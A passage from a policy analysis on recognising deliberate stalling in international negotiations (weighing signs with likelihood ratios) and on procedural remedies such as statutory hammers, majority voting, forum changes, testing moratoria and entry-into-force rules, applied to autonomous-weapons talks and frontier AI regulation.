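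Nearly half of the entries are "unknown", and they are unevenly spread. There is more evidence about the United States in 1955 because its archives are open, and about Russia in 2026 because an observer recorded successive drafts. The EU row is almost empty because the committee works in confidence. A row may therefore show few signs of stalling only because outsiders couldn't see much, so ranking the seven participants by counting entries would be a mistake.

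In the American entries for 1955, suspending the old terms fills two columns, but it was one decision and should count once. The United States could also say that nobody had really met its demand, because the dispute over inspection remained. Russia's conduct in Geneva is somewhat stronger evidence of stalling because it involved several separate acts, though open refusal explains part of it.

In the forest talks, the United States asked for a forum without power and then supported it. This shows only that the United States was consistent. Its support would have been good evidence of sincerity if it had asked for something binding.

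The restraint column has no example of a party holding back. The closest example in the cases is Anthropic's training delay, which was not part of a negotiation.

### How far each sign should move an observer

An observer can use Bayes' rule to weigh the signs. They start with the odds that a party is stalling and multiply them by a likelihood ratio for each new sign. The ratio is the chance of seeing that sign if the party is stalling, divided by the chance of seeing it if the party is sincere. A sign that stalling and sincere parties show equally often has a ratio of 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

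Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance, or odds of 3 to 7, that a government is stalling. The chances below are invented.

| What the observer sees | Chance if stalling | Chance if sincere | Ratio | Probability of stalling afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The talks last more than five years | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 39% |
| Delegates lack instructions on an expected proposal | 50% | 25% | 2 | 46% |
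| The government refuses every end date | 60% | 20% | 3 | 56% |
| It withdraws its own terms after others accept them | 40% | 5% | 8 | 77% |
| It accepts a costly pause during the talks | 5% | 25% | 0.2 | 8% |

Each row starts again from 30 per cent. For the withdrawn terms, the odds rise from 3/7 to 24/7, a probability of 24/31, or 77 per cent.

Nearly all the stallers in the example have long talks, but so do most sincere parties, so long talks barely raise the estimated chance that a party is stalling. Fewer stallers withdraw their own terms, but sincere parties very rarely do, so a withdrawal raises the estimate much more. Conduct that an honest party would have little reason to engage in is therefore better evidence of stalling than conduct that merely looks bad.

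If a party accepts a pause that puts it at a disadvantage, that is strong evidence of sincerity, but the absence of such a pause is weak evidence of stalling. On these figures, 95 per cent of stallers and 75 per cent of sincere parties do not pause, a ratio of about 1.3, so seeing no pause raises the estimated probability of stalling only from 30 to 35 per cent. This matters for AI, where hardly anyone has accepted such a pause.

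The experiment gives a rough idea of what a measured ratio might look like. Six of the nine stallers made their first offer only after the ministry asked for one, but only one of the nine sincere negotiators in that comparison did, which gives a ratio of 6. Stallers and sincere negotiators cancelled sessions about equally often, a ratio of about 1. The groups were so small that one student acting differently would have changed these figures a lot.

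Multiplying the ratios for several signs can overstate the probability of stalling if the signs share a cause. If the government in the example talks for more than five years, sends delegates without instructions and refuses every end date, the observer might multiply by 1.5, 2 and 3 and arrive at 79 per cent. But a divided cabinet could explain both the missing instructions and the missing date. If those two signs together deserve a ratio of only 3, the probability is 66 per cent.

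The starting estimate matters as well. If only 10 per cent of parties in similar talks were stalling, withdrawn terms would raise the probability that a party is stalling to 47 per cent. Nobody has a good count of how many parties stall, so two observers could see the same conduct and reasonably reach different conclusions.

### Where the signs mislead

A staller can learn these tests. In Atlanta, the spokesman's remark about fulfilling an obligation suggests he had the legal standard in mind, and attending meetings and making a small late offer counted in the hotel's favour. Once negotiators know that refusing every end date looks bad, a staller can accept one and expect to extend it later. If only 25 per cent of stallers then refused, compared with 20 per cent of sincere parties, the ratio would fall from 3 to 1.25. Restraint that requires a sacrifice should remain more reliable, because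 a staller can't fake it without giving up some of what it hoped to gain from the delay.

The size of a delegation is also hard to interpret. A large team of lawyers isn't reliable evidence that a government is serious about the talks. Teams like the American and Russian ones in Geneva could be there to make sure their governments can comply with an agreement, or to wear the other delegations down. A small delegation may reply late, make few proposals and ask for more time because three people are covering six meetings, which can make it look like the stallers in the experiment.

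Most of the participants in these cases are coalitions with mixed motives, from Eisenhower's divided administration to the 57 governments that voted to postpone the shipping framework. Whether "the United States" or "the majority" was stalling may therefore have no single answer. It is often more useful to find out which ministry or member is blocking an agreement, and whether the others could overrule it.

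Accusing a sincere party of stalling can damage talks that were working. The party may harden its position or leave, and its opponents at home can say that concessions earn no credit. An accusation can also be a tactic. In the labour case *Bottom Line Enterprises*, an employer accused a union of stalling after it cancelled a session, and used the delay to justify imposing its own terms.

How sure an observer needs to be that a delegation is stalling depends on what they plan to do about it. Asking the delegation which end date it would accept does little harm if it turns out to be sincere, so a modest suspicion is enough. Denouncing it in public, or starting a rival negotiation without it, requires much better evidence.

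Even a correct diagnosis of stalling can go out of date. In September 2013 Glozman and colleagues suggested that Iran's nuclear talks showed some of the signs they had found in their experiment. They quoted the new president, Hassan Rouhani, who had said of earlier talks that "while we were talking with the Europeans in Tehran, we were installing equipment". Two months later his government signed an interim agreement limiting its nuclear programme, and in 2015 it signed a full one.

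## Rules of procedure that make stalling harder

A rule that makes delay less rewarding can work even when negotiators do not know who is stalling, because it affects every party that benefits from delay, whatever its motives. Such a rule can also hurt parties that are slow for honest reasons.

### Fallback rules

Some of the best evidence on fallback rules comes from American law on hazardous waste. In 1976 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 18 months to write rules for handling such waste. Hill (1991) reports in *An Overview of RCRA* that the agency missed the deadline and issued the main rules between 1980 and 1982, under a court order.

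Congress responded in 1984 with amendments that set 76 new deadlines. Eight of them had a "hammer," a strict rule that would take effect automatically if EPA missed the date. Several hammers would have banned companies from disposing of particular wastes on land. EPA's own rules would let companies bury the waste once they had treated it, so companies that would normally welcome a late rule now had a reason to want one on time.

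GAO's *New Approach Needed to Manage the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act* (1988), a report by Congress's audit office, counted how many of the deadlines EPA had dealt with by April 1988.

| Type of deadline | Due by April 1988 | Action completed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a hammer | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Without a hammer | 62 | 24 | 39% |

EPA finished the three hammer rules on time, one a week early, one a day early and one on the deadline, but it completed some of the other 24 actions late. The fourth hammer applied to 150 petitions from companies that wanted their waste exempted from the rules. EPA decided 147 of them in time, and the companies behind the other three automatically lost their temporary exemptions.

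Four deadlines are too few to prove much. Even if hammers made no difference and EPA had a 39 per cent chance of completing each action, it would have completed at least three of the four about 16 per cent of the time. Congress may also have attached hammers to subjects EPA would have put first anyway.

The later deadlines add to the evidence. EPA had to set treatment standards for most of the remaining wastes in three rounds, ending in May 1990. If EPA missed either of the first two deadlines, Congress's "soft hammer" let companies keep using landfills under certain conditions if they certified that they had no practical alternative. EPA's *Land Disposal Restrictions for Second Third Scheduled Wastes* left some wastes under this weaker rule in 1989. A full ban would have applied to any wastes still without standards after the third deadline, and EPA (1990) announced the last standards on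 the day of that deadline.

Congress also gave EPA six months to set standards for each newly listed waste, but did not provide for an automatic ban on land disposal if the agency missed the deadline. According to EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*, the agency missed those deadlines, an environmental group sued, and EPA issued further rules between 1991 and 1998.

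US federal agencies often miss ordinary deadlines. The think tank R Street (2018) estimated that they met fewer than half of the deadlines it studied from 1995 to 2014, but nearly 80 per cent of those set by courts. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* describes hammers, which are consequences written into law that take effect if an agency misses a deadline, as effective at making agencies act on time but rarely used by Congress.

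Hammers also have drawbacks. EPA's head of waste policy, Porter (1986), called them "more draconian" than the agency's normal requirements. They can lead an agency to neglect more important work in order to meet a deadline. GAO found that the 1984 deadlines drew staff away from work without deadlines, including the clean-up of about 2,500 sites that might be leaking.

Lipton (2026) argues in *Statutory Hammers* that hammers also change how companies behave. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress wrote strict mortgage standards that would take effect if a new consumer agency did not issue its own rules within 18 months. Lenders supplied data, won some changes and did not sue. By contrast, Congress set no default figure when it told the Federal Reserve to limit the fees that shops pay on debit card purchases. The Federal Reserve first proposed 12 cents, then settled on 21 cents plus a small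 percentage, and the limit was still in court in 2026.

Lipton says banks had nothing to lose by challenging the debit card rule, because they could charge more without it. But the lawsuits he describes came from merchants who wanted a lower limit. So the comparison is better support for his point about the agency, which may have raised the limit because it feared the banks, than for his point about who sues.

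The earlier payoff example helps show how strong a fallback has to be. There, talking was worth 3 a year to both stallers. Agreement was worth 2 to the reluctant staller and 1 to the determined one, while walking out was worth 1 to the reluctant staller and 2 to the determined one. Suppose a fallback takes effect after five years. The table shows what each staller then does and its total payoff over ten years.

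| Fallback | Reluctant staller | Determined staller |
|---|---|---|
| None | Keeps talking: 30 | Keeps talking: 30 |
| Makes talking worth 0.5, but doesn't affect parties that leave | Signs: 25 | Walks out: 25 |
| Makes both talking and leaving worth 1.5 | Signs: 25 | Refuses to sign: 22.5 |
| Makes both talking and leaving worth 0.5 | Signs: 25 | Signs: 20 |

Both stallers keep talking until the fallback begins. The reluctant staller then signs under any of these fallbacks. The determined staller signs only if it can't escape the fallback by leaving and it prefers the agreement to the fallback.

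A legislature can meet both conditions, because it can bind a company that has walked out of a consultation. Governments negotiating a treaty usually can't bind one another this way. They also have to agree on the fallback in advance, which may be as hard as agreeing on the treaty. And a fallback is much less effective if someone can decline to use it, as the European Commission could with the fallback for the EU's code of practice.

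### Voting, consensus minus one and opting out

Majority voting prevents any one state from blocking an agreement. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the finished text of an arms trade treaty at a UN conference that worked by consensus. Supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3. The treaty took effect in December 2014.

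A vote to adopt a treaty cannot make countries join it. Russia abstained in the vote on the Arms Trade Treaty and has not joined. China also abstained, but it joined in 2020. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. A majority can also vote for delay, as it did on the shipping framework.

Governments sometimes agree in advance that a vote will bind everyone. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, a two-thirds majority that includes most developed and most developing countries can speed up cuts in chemicals the treaty already covers. The change then binds every party, including those that voted against it. The parties have always reached consensus instead of voting. The possibility of losing a vote may have encouraged them to compromise, but it's hard to know how much.

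A smaller change is consensus minus one, under which a single objection cannot block a decision. The body now called the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe adopted a narrow version in January 1992. That version lets the other members take political action against a state without its consent if it has clearly and grossly violated its commitments. They used it six months later to suspend Yugoslavia.

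Consensus minus one is weak because a blocker needs only one ally. A general rule of this kind would have settled the dispute at Cancún, where Bolivia objected alone. In Geneva in November 2026, it would have worked only if the United States had been unwilling to join Russia in objecting. It would at least have made the American position clearer, because Washington could not have relied on Russia alone to stop the text.

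An opt-out procedure lets a government avoid a rule without stopping others from adopting it. When the World Health Assembly amends the International Health Regulations, the change binds every member state that doesn't reject it by a deadline. The assembly adopted amendments in June 2024. The United States rejected them in July 2025, and they took effect for most other countries two months later.

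Under this rule, silence counts as consent, so a government that dislikes a change has to refuse openly. The rule works best when each country benefits from adopting a change even if some others don't. If countries fear losing business or military advantage to those that opt out, a refusal by one important country may lead to many more.

### Changing the forum

Supporters of a landmine ban and supporters of a cluster munitions ban each gave up on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where countries are now discussing autonomous weapons. Both groups agreed on a treaty elsewhere within two years.

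| | Anti-personnel landmines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Result in the convention | Weak restrictions, May 1996 | No mandate to negotiate a ban, November 2006 |
| New process begins | Ottawa, October 1996 | Oslo, February 2007 |
| Treaty text adopted | Oslo, September 1997 | Dublin, May 2008 |
| Opened for signature | December 1997; 122 states signed | December 2008; 94 states signed |
| In force | March 1999 | August 2010 |
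| Approximate membership in early 2026 | 160 | 110 |

At the end of the first Ottawa meeting, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return 14 months later to sign a landmine treaty they had not yet negotiated, which gave the talks a set goal and a deadline. The final negotiations in Oslo allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States attended and asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea. When the other governments refused, it declined to join.

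The United States, Russia, China and India stayed out of both treaties, but the landmine treaty still seems to have influenced some of them. International trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped, and the United States hardly used them after the 1991 Gulf War. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosives left behind by war fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013. The treaty accounts for only part of that fall, because some wars had ended and clearance teams had been at work.

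Casualties later rose again, and the war in Ukraine showed how limited the treaties' influence could be. Russia laid mines on a very large scale. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved sending anti-personnel mines in 2024. Ukraine belongs to the landmine treaty, but in 2025 it said it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty does not allow suspension.

Lithuania left the cluster munition treaty in March 2025. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty. All five border Russia and argued that they could no longer give up a defensive weapon that Russia was free to use. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in.

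A change of forum can also make the original talks harder. In 2011 the parties to the conventional weapons convention considered a protocol banning cluster munitions made before 1980. The United States supported it and said it would apply to large stockpiles that the 2008 treaty banning these weapons did not reach. About 50 governments opposed the draft, many because it would have given legal cover to newer cluster munitions. They had good reason to protect the ban, but no protocol followed, so the main holders of these weapons were still not bound by even the weaker rule.

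Governments can also change forums to avoid obligations. Rowan (2019), in *Participation and cooperation in global climate governance*, counted more than 60 climate institutions outside the main UN process. Some states joined because they thought the UN talks were too slow. Rowan argues that others, which feared a costly treaty, joined bodies focused on negotiation and worked to undermine effective cooperation. The landmine and cluster munition processes lowered this risk by stating at the start that the goal was a ban.

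### Restraint while the talks continue

A party gains less from delay if it has to stop the disputed activity during the talks. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried this with nuclear tests in 1958. The United States and Britain offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October, when test-ban talks opened in Geneva. All three governments hurried through tests in the preceding weeks, and the Soviet Union carried out two more in early November. All three then stopped testing for almost 34 months.

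The moratorium was voluntary, and no inspectors checked it. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower said that the United States considered itself free to resume tests but would give notice first. France, which was not part of the arrangement, exploded its first nuclear weapon in February 1960.

On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it set off the first bomb two days later. It carried out more than 50 tests that autumn, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have been getting ready while their diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the first Soviet explosion.

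The moratorium prevented many nuclear tests, but it also gave the Soviet Union much of what it wanted from a treaty without the inspections that Washington demanded. Pausing an activity during talks can therefore remove one party's reason to sign. An end date might have kept up the pressure to reach an agreement, though it would also have let both sides prepare to resume testing on that date.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on a partial nuclear test ban in less than two weeks of talks in July 1963. They left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. The earlier pause in testing may have helped by showing that a ban was possible, but the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also given both superpowers a new reason to cooperate.

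### When a treaty takes effect

A government that fails to stop a treaty during negotiations may get a second chance before the treaty takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would prohibit all nuclear explosions. India blocked it in the Conference on Disarmament, which decides by consensus, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

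Changing the forum got around India's veto, but the treaty's own terms restored it. The treaty takes effect only after 44 named states, including India, have ratified it. All 44 took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Nine ratifications are still missing: those of the United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Egypt and Iran. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

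These states were named for an honest reason, which was that no nuclear power wanted to give up testing while a rival stayed free to continue. Britain, China and Russia pressed for a strict rule. But a government that wants no treaty can make the same demand, because requiring every named state to join gives each one a veto.

The treaty has had some effect anyway. Its monitoring stations can detect tests around the world, and North Korea was the only country to announce a nuclear test between mid-1998 and the end of 2025. But countries can't request on-site inspections under the treaty until it takes effect.

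The landmine treaty needed 40 ratifications from any states, so no single country could hold it up. Climate treaties have required both a minimum number of countries and a minimum share of emissions. The Kyoto Protocol needed 55 countries, including developed countries responsible for 55 per cent of that group's 1990 emissions. When the United States, with 36 per cent, rejected it in 2001, the treaty could not take effect without Russia, which had about 17 per cent. The Paris Agreement applied a 55 per cent threshold to global emissions and took effect in less than a year.

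### Clear mandates and published records

A negotiating mandate that specifies the legal form of the agreement makes it harder for parties to reopen that question later. In 1995 governments agreed in Berlin to negotiate "a protocol or another legal instrument" on climate by 1997, and they met that deadline with the Kyoto Protocol. The vaguer Bali mandate left delegates in Copenhagen free to settle for less than a treaty.

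Even with a good mandate, talks can fail if one party can veto the result. In 2022 governments told negotiators to finish a legally binding treaty on plastic pollution by the end of 2024. The talks failed in South Korea that December and again in Geneva in August 2025, partly because oil producers opposed limits on plastic production. But the deadline made the failure obvious, and governments then had to choose between extending the talks and moving them elsewhere. They chose to extend them.

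Publishing the names of the governments that asked for changes to each draft also makes stalling harder, though it works more slowly. Outsiders can then see who reopened a settled point or objected after winning a concession. In the Geneva weapons talks, such a record would show who removed the provision on modified weapons.

Publicity can encourage posturing, as it did in the disarmament talks of the 1950s, and negotiators may need privacy to try out a compromise before their governments have approved it. A reasonable arrangement would be to hold exploratory talks in private, then publish every formal amendment and its sponsor soon after each session.

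### Rules without the leading powers

The main objection to voting and changing forums is that they may produce rules for the countries whose behaviour matters least. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it.

Victor (2016), in *What the Framework Convention on Climate Change Teaches Us About Cooperation*, argues that when countries want very different things, a universal agreement tends to require only what the least ambitious will accept. He prefers to start with small groups that can make progress on part of the problem.

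But Victor also gives a reason not to insist on binding rules. Research on acid rain and North Sea pollution in Europe found that binding commitments made governments cautious, because they were not sure they could comply. They promised more when the targets were non-binding, and regular reviews then pushed them to carry out their promises. This argument is good when governments share a goal but doubt they can reach it, and less convincing when a government is stalling because it doesn't want the goal.

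How much a treaty loses when major powers stay out depends on the problem. A country that clears its own minefields protects its people whether or not Russia joins the treaty banning landmines. A limit on the most capable AI models would achieve much less without the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based. Other governments can still impose rules on a foreign company that wants to sell in their markets, but they have little control over a model that the company uses only at home.

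### Applying the designs

The table shows which designs supporters of binding rules could adopt without the consent of current opponents. Russia and the United States are the main opponents of binding rules on autonomous weapons, while the American administration and its allies in Congress are the main opponents of binding rules on frontier AI developers.

| Design | Autonomous weapons | Frontier AI developers |
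|---|---|---|
| Fallback rule | Not in the Geneva group, but supporters can announce their own | Yes, in EU or state law |
| Majority voting | Yes, in the UN General Assembly | Already normal in legislatures, though most US bills need 60 senators to end debate |
| Change of forum | Yes | Yes, though Congress could override state laws |
| Interim restraint | Only for countries that volunteer | Yes, by EU or state law, or by companies that volunteer |
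| Entry into force without named states | Yes, in a separate treaty | Yes, in a separate treaty |
| Clear mandate and end date | Yes, in a new forum | Yes, in a new forum |
| Published records | Each government can publish its own proposals | Each legislator or company can publish its own drafts |

### Autonomous weapons after November 2026

The Geneva group has until the end of 2028, and its members can't add a voting rule or a fallback unless Russia and the United States agree. But supporters of a treaty could announce now that they will begin negotiations elsewhere in January 2029 if the group has not recommended a binding protocol by then. Nobody could veto that announcement, and it would make blocking the Geneva talks less useful.

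The threat to leave Geneva would be more credible if a government offered to host the talks and the supporters published a draft and a date for signature. They could also make the treaty take effect after a fixed number of ratifications, regardless of which states ratify. Some of the 98 states that Stop Killer Robots counted may not want to leave Geneva, but a smaller group that has publicly committed would be more convincing than a long list of undecided countries.

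The landmine process took 14 months from the first Ottawa meeting to signature, and the cluster munition process took 22 months from the first Oslo meeting. If supporters waited until January 2029 to begin and then moved at the same speed, they would have a treaty between March and November 2030. They could start sooner, either in the General Assembly or in a separate conference, but governments that still hope for a result in Geneva might stay away.

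A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia and the United States would probably influence them less than the landmine treaty influenced the United States. Inspectors can recognise a landmine, but a weapon's autonomy may depend on software they can't see. Armies had also used landmines for decades before many gave them up, while they are only beginning to learn how useful autonomy is. Members would also face the same fear as the countries that left the landmine treaty. A narrow ban on weapons whose effects nobody can limit might hold better than a ban on all autonomous weapons, because members would give up less military value.

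### Frontier AI developers

The EU can regulate models sold in its market without American consent. It already imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, and it could add a fallback that takes effect without a decision by the Commission. For example, the fallback could require developers to let an approved outside body test each new model before release if regulators have not put another testing rule in place by a fixed date. This would give developers a reason to help write a better rule. Lawmakers could still postpone the fallback, as they did with the high-risk duties, but only by passing a new law.

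California and other states could do something similar, though their rules would be less secure because Congress can override state laws. The three-year limit in the Obernolte–Trahan bill would at least be a mild fallback, since companies would know that state laws might return. A stronger version would leave existing state laws in force until a federal safety standard took effect.

Congress could include a hammer in a federal AI law. Lipton warns that legislators will be tempted to leave the hard decisions on AI to agencies, and that without hammers there may be almost no regulation. But a federal hammer would need the president's acceptance or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Legislators would also have to choose a default that still made sense after a few years of fast technical change. A duty to allow outside testing would probably stay relevant longer than a numerical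 limit on a model's size or abilities.

Companies can accept interim restraint without waiting for a law. The test moratorium suggests that they should define it precisely, let someone check it, and say in advance what would end it. A joint pause by several leading developers would also need a clear rule on preparation, because a company could keep collecting data and building computing capacity while it formally trained nothing. A pause with no link to a future law could reduce the pressure to pass one.

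A majority of the UN General Assembly could give the AI Dialogue a mandate to draft a treaty when it reviews the Dialogue in its 2027–28 session. The United States could vote against the mandate but not block it. Supporters might start with a duty to report serious AI incidents, which would be useful to the treaty's members even if Washington and Beijing did not join at first. Limits on training the most powerful models would be a poor first choice, because they would depend almost entirely on the countries most likely to stay out.
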